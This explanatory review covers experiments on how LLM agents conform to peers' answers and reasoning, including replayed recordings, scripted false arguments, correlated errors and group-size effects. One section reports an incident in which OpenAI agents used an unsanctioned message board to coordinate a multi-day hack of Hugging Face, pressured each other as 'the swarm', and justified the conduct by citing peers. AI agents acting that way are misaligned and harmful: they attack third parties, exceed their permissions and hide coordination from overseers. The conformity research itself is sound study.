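A list of peers' answer letters leaves out their reasoning. In the recorded-peer experiment, when GPT-4o agents started with the right answer and no peers agreed with them, 68.4% switched to a wrong answer after seeing only the peers' answers, and 95.9% did so after also reading their reasoning. Reasoning also helped agents that started with a wrong answer no peers shared, raising the share that corrected it from 60.1% to 75.8%. It made little difference to agents that started with the right answer and had three peers who agreed.

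These gains and losses cancelled out in the group's majority vote. Compared with self-reflection, reading the peers' reasoning changed 107 majority votes from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong. It also used 57% more tokens, the units of text that models process.

Hao and colleagues also tested how much the content of a reason matters, using one scripted peer and 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed likely to be misled. A bare wrong answer persuaded GPT-4o 64.4% of the time. Adding vague text, such as a claim that the option fitted the overall context of the question, raised this to 78.2%, and adding a plausible but false argument about the question raised it to 87.0%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the rates were 20.0%, 11.8% and 37.2%, so the vague text made the wrong answer less persuasive. Selecting cases this way inflates the rates, but the difference between the models suggests that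 ranking models by how often bare answers persuade them may not hold when peers give reasons.

Live peers can also change their minds. Suppose two agents estimate a quantity at 40 and 60, and each moves 30% of the way towards the other in every round. They are at 46 and 54 after one round, 48.4 and 51.6 after two, and eventually converge on 50. If the second agent is instead a recording that repeats 60, the first moves to 46, then 50.2, then 53.1, and eventually converges on 60. Replaying a genuine answer for several rounds therefore turns it into a committed agent.

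Models can change their answers much less than this in real discussions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models debate 50 questions of political and social opinion, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile at each turn. Depending on the group, models reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. But a model's last choice matched its first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

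The models often expressed agreement with their peers but rarely changed their choices to match, so the amount of conformity found here depends on which of these is used to measure it. Some models may have kept their initial answers because they could see them throughout. Opinion questions also have no right answer that could lead a mistaken model to change its first choice.

### Errors that peers share

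Live and recorded peers make their own mistakes, and different models often make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A subject shown all 15 answers would nearly always see the right one, but most of its peers would sometimes be wrong.

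Choosing peers from different companies doesn't make them independent. In one of the datasets in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, every pair of models chose the same wrong option on more than 12.7% of the questions both missed, the rate expected if they had picked wrong options at random. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of the same pattern across providers on 46 difficult science questions. Four models all missed the same six questions, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be highly confident. The sample is small, and one of the comparisons, based on 12 questions, was not statistically significant.

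Correlation reduces how much the peers' agreement is worth. If the errors of n peers have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent peers. With five peers and a correlation of 0.6, that is about 1.5. A subject that gives five copies of one model little more weight than a single peer may therefore be reasoning well, whereas the same behaviour towards five people who had worked separately would waste information. A script with five invented names leaves the subject to guess which case applies.

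Live discussions can also produce errors that look like peer influence. In the debates in *Silent Dissent*, the accuracy of Qwen3.6 27B's most common answer fell from 78% in the first round of discussion to 30% in the second. Of 648 agents that had been right in the first round, 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given, and only two adopted a peer's answer. The researchers could not explain the drop. If they had recorded only that right answers turned wrong after discussion, they would have counted the drop as strong conformity.

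### How group size changes the outcome

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies how the number of agents affects variation between runs with live agents. It uses the naming game with two words and no committed agents.

For GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", a single agent with no memory of earlier games had no clear preference, but populations did:

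| Number of agents | Chance of settling on "African" | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 0.240 |
| 10 | 72.0% | 0.202 |
| 100 | 98.1% | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | about 100% | about 0 |

The last column is p(1 − p), where p is the chance in the middle column. Variation between runs nearly disappears in large populations, even without scripted agents. Chance differences in early pairings average out, so any slight tendency in how the model responds to its memories largely determines the result.

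Flint and colleagues describe the large-population case with an equation. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the chance that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting one with memory j. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term represents agents leaving state k, and the second represents agents arriving. The equation has no random term, so identical starting populations always end up the same. The equation describes a population well only above a certain size, which ranges from two agents for one pair of words to about 10,000 for another.

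A group's choice can differ from its members' individual preferences even when results vary little between runs. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A study with groups of five and one with groups of 24 could therefore report opposite results for the same model, each with narrow error bars.

### Matching exposure without fixing the words

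Researchers can control how much the subjects see while letting the peers determine the content. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) built a simulated social network in which 12 agents with assigned personas wrote short posts about platform policy and voted on one another's posts over six rounds. An agent saw only the topic in some trials and five posts from the previous round, ranked by the other agents' likes, in others.

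The feed made the agents' final posts slightly more alike in vocabulary. Similarity rose by 0.008 for four smaller models and 0.011 for three larger ones, on a scale where 0 means no words in common and 1 means the same mix of words. Agents with the feed saw peers' posts and saw them ranked, while the other agents saw neither, so the increase can't be attributed to the ranking. Showing some agents the feed in random order would separate the two effects.

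The researchers also tested whether several accounts that push one view persuade more than a single account. Several accounts usually reach more people too, so the researchers kept exposure equal. Each of the 12 agents saw exactly one adversarial post in each of the five rounds after the first, for a total of 60 whether one account or four wrote them. On a stance scale from −3 to 3, four accounts moved the smaller models 0.06 points further than one account did and the larger models 0.04 points less, but the intervals for both differences included zero.

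The adversarial accounts were instructed peers. The four accounts phrased the argument differently, so the test compared not only four accounts with one but also a varied campaign with a repetitive one. Matching the number of posts still ruled out reach as an explanation, which would have been hard to do in a study of a real network.

The confirmatory trials produced 35,616 posts, but Usman and Williamson based their error bars on 112 matched sets of trials, because posts within a trial affect one another.

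### Agents observed outside an experiment

A real incident can reveal peer influence among agents that no experimenter set up, but it cannot isolate the effect of that influence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. *LLMs Trust Their Own*, citing the investigation, describes agents that called themselves "the swarm" and put strong pressure on one another to follow the group's norms, and Gizmodo (2026) reports that some justified their conduct by pointing to their peers. But the agents had similar tasks and probably similar training, so many might have behaved the same way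 alone. No agents were randomly assigned to work without the message board for comparison, and an agent's own explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour.

### Recording peers and replaying them

Recorded peers, drawn at random from a pool of genuine answers and reasoning, are a compromise between a script and a live group. Another laboratory can show the same answers to a new model, as it could with a script.

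Reusing recorded answers can greatly reduce the number of model calls. Suppose a researcher wants to test ten models on 200 questions, with five different groups of five peers for each question. If the peers are live and answer once each, the 10,000 trials take 60,000 calls. Recording 20 answers per question takes 4,000 calls, and the trials take another 10,000, for a total of 14,000. Twenty answers can form 15,504 different groups of five, but these overlap heavily, so the researcher can't treat them as independent samples.

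Drawing the peers from a separate pool also solves a problem in Hao and colleagues' design, where the subject belonged to the group whose answers it saw. If three of the five agents chose A and two chose B, an agent that chose A saw two peers for each answer, while one that chose B saw three for A and one for B. The peer answers a subject saw therefore depended partly on its own answer. With a separate pool, subjects that gave different first answers can see the same peers.

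Replay can keep some of the detail of a live discussion too. Qian took transcripts of live debates, replaced a peer's objection with neutral filler of the same length, and compared how a model rated its own earlier position after each version. In 46 of 55 cases, Qwen3.8 27B's most likely rating was complete agreement after the filler and only general agreement after the objection. A second model, Inkling, rarely changed its rating. Everything before the replaced message was the same, so the objection must have caused the difference.

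A recording can't respond to its partners. Flint and colleagues got round this by simulating agents from tables of a model's choice probabilities, like those that Passaro and colleagues used. The tables record how a model behaves instead of what it said, so the simulated agents can react to their partners. The method works only because an agent with two words to choose from and a memory of up to five games can have just 1,365 different memories. No table could cover everything that a peer might read in an open conversation.

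Recordings have other weaknesses. They go out of date as models change, and a pool of answers to easy questions will contain very few errors. The reasons in them were not written in reply to the subject, so they may persuade less than an argument that addresses the subject's own mistake.

### Answers from real people

Two studies whose peers were human only in name cannot show how a model treats what people actually say. *LLMs Trust Their Own* put the label "human participant" on answers that the researchers had chosen, so the experiment measured how models respond to the label. Usman and Williamson planned to replay discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, but they ran that part only with synthetic placeholders.

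Whether the peers are people or models could matter because the two make different mistakes. People probably share fewer of the subject's misconceptions than copies of the same model do. A human majority might therefore more often be wrong when the subject is right, or right when the subject is wrong, and both cases are useful for studying conformity.

A researcher could separate the effect of an answer's source from the effect of its label by collecting answers from people and from models, showing each with a human or an AI label, and comparing all four combinations. If only the label matters, people's answers and models' answers will have the same effect under the same label. The researcher would also have to match the two sets of answers for accuracy, since otherwise the model being tested might follow people less simply because their answers were worse.

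Much of the material for opinion questions already exists. GlobalOpinionQA, the source of Qian's debate questions, draws on international surveys and includes how people in different countries answered. A researcher could sample peers from those distributions, for example by showing a subject the views of five randomly chosen respondents from one country. Collecting new answers would avoid the risk that a model was trained on the published ones. Free text also makes the label harder to vary, because a model may detect from the style that a person wrote a comment labelled as an AI's.
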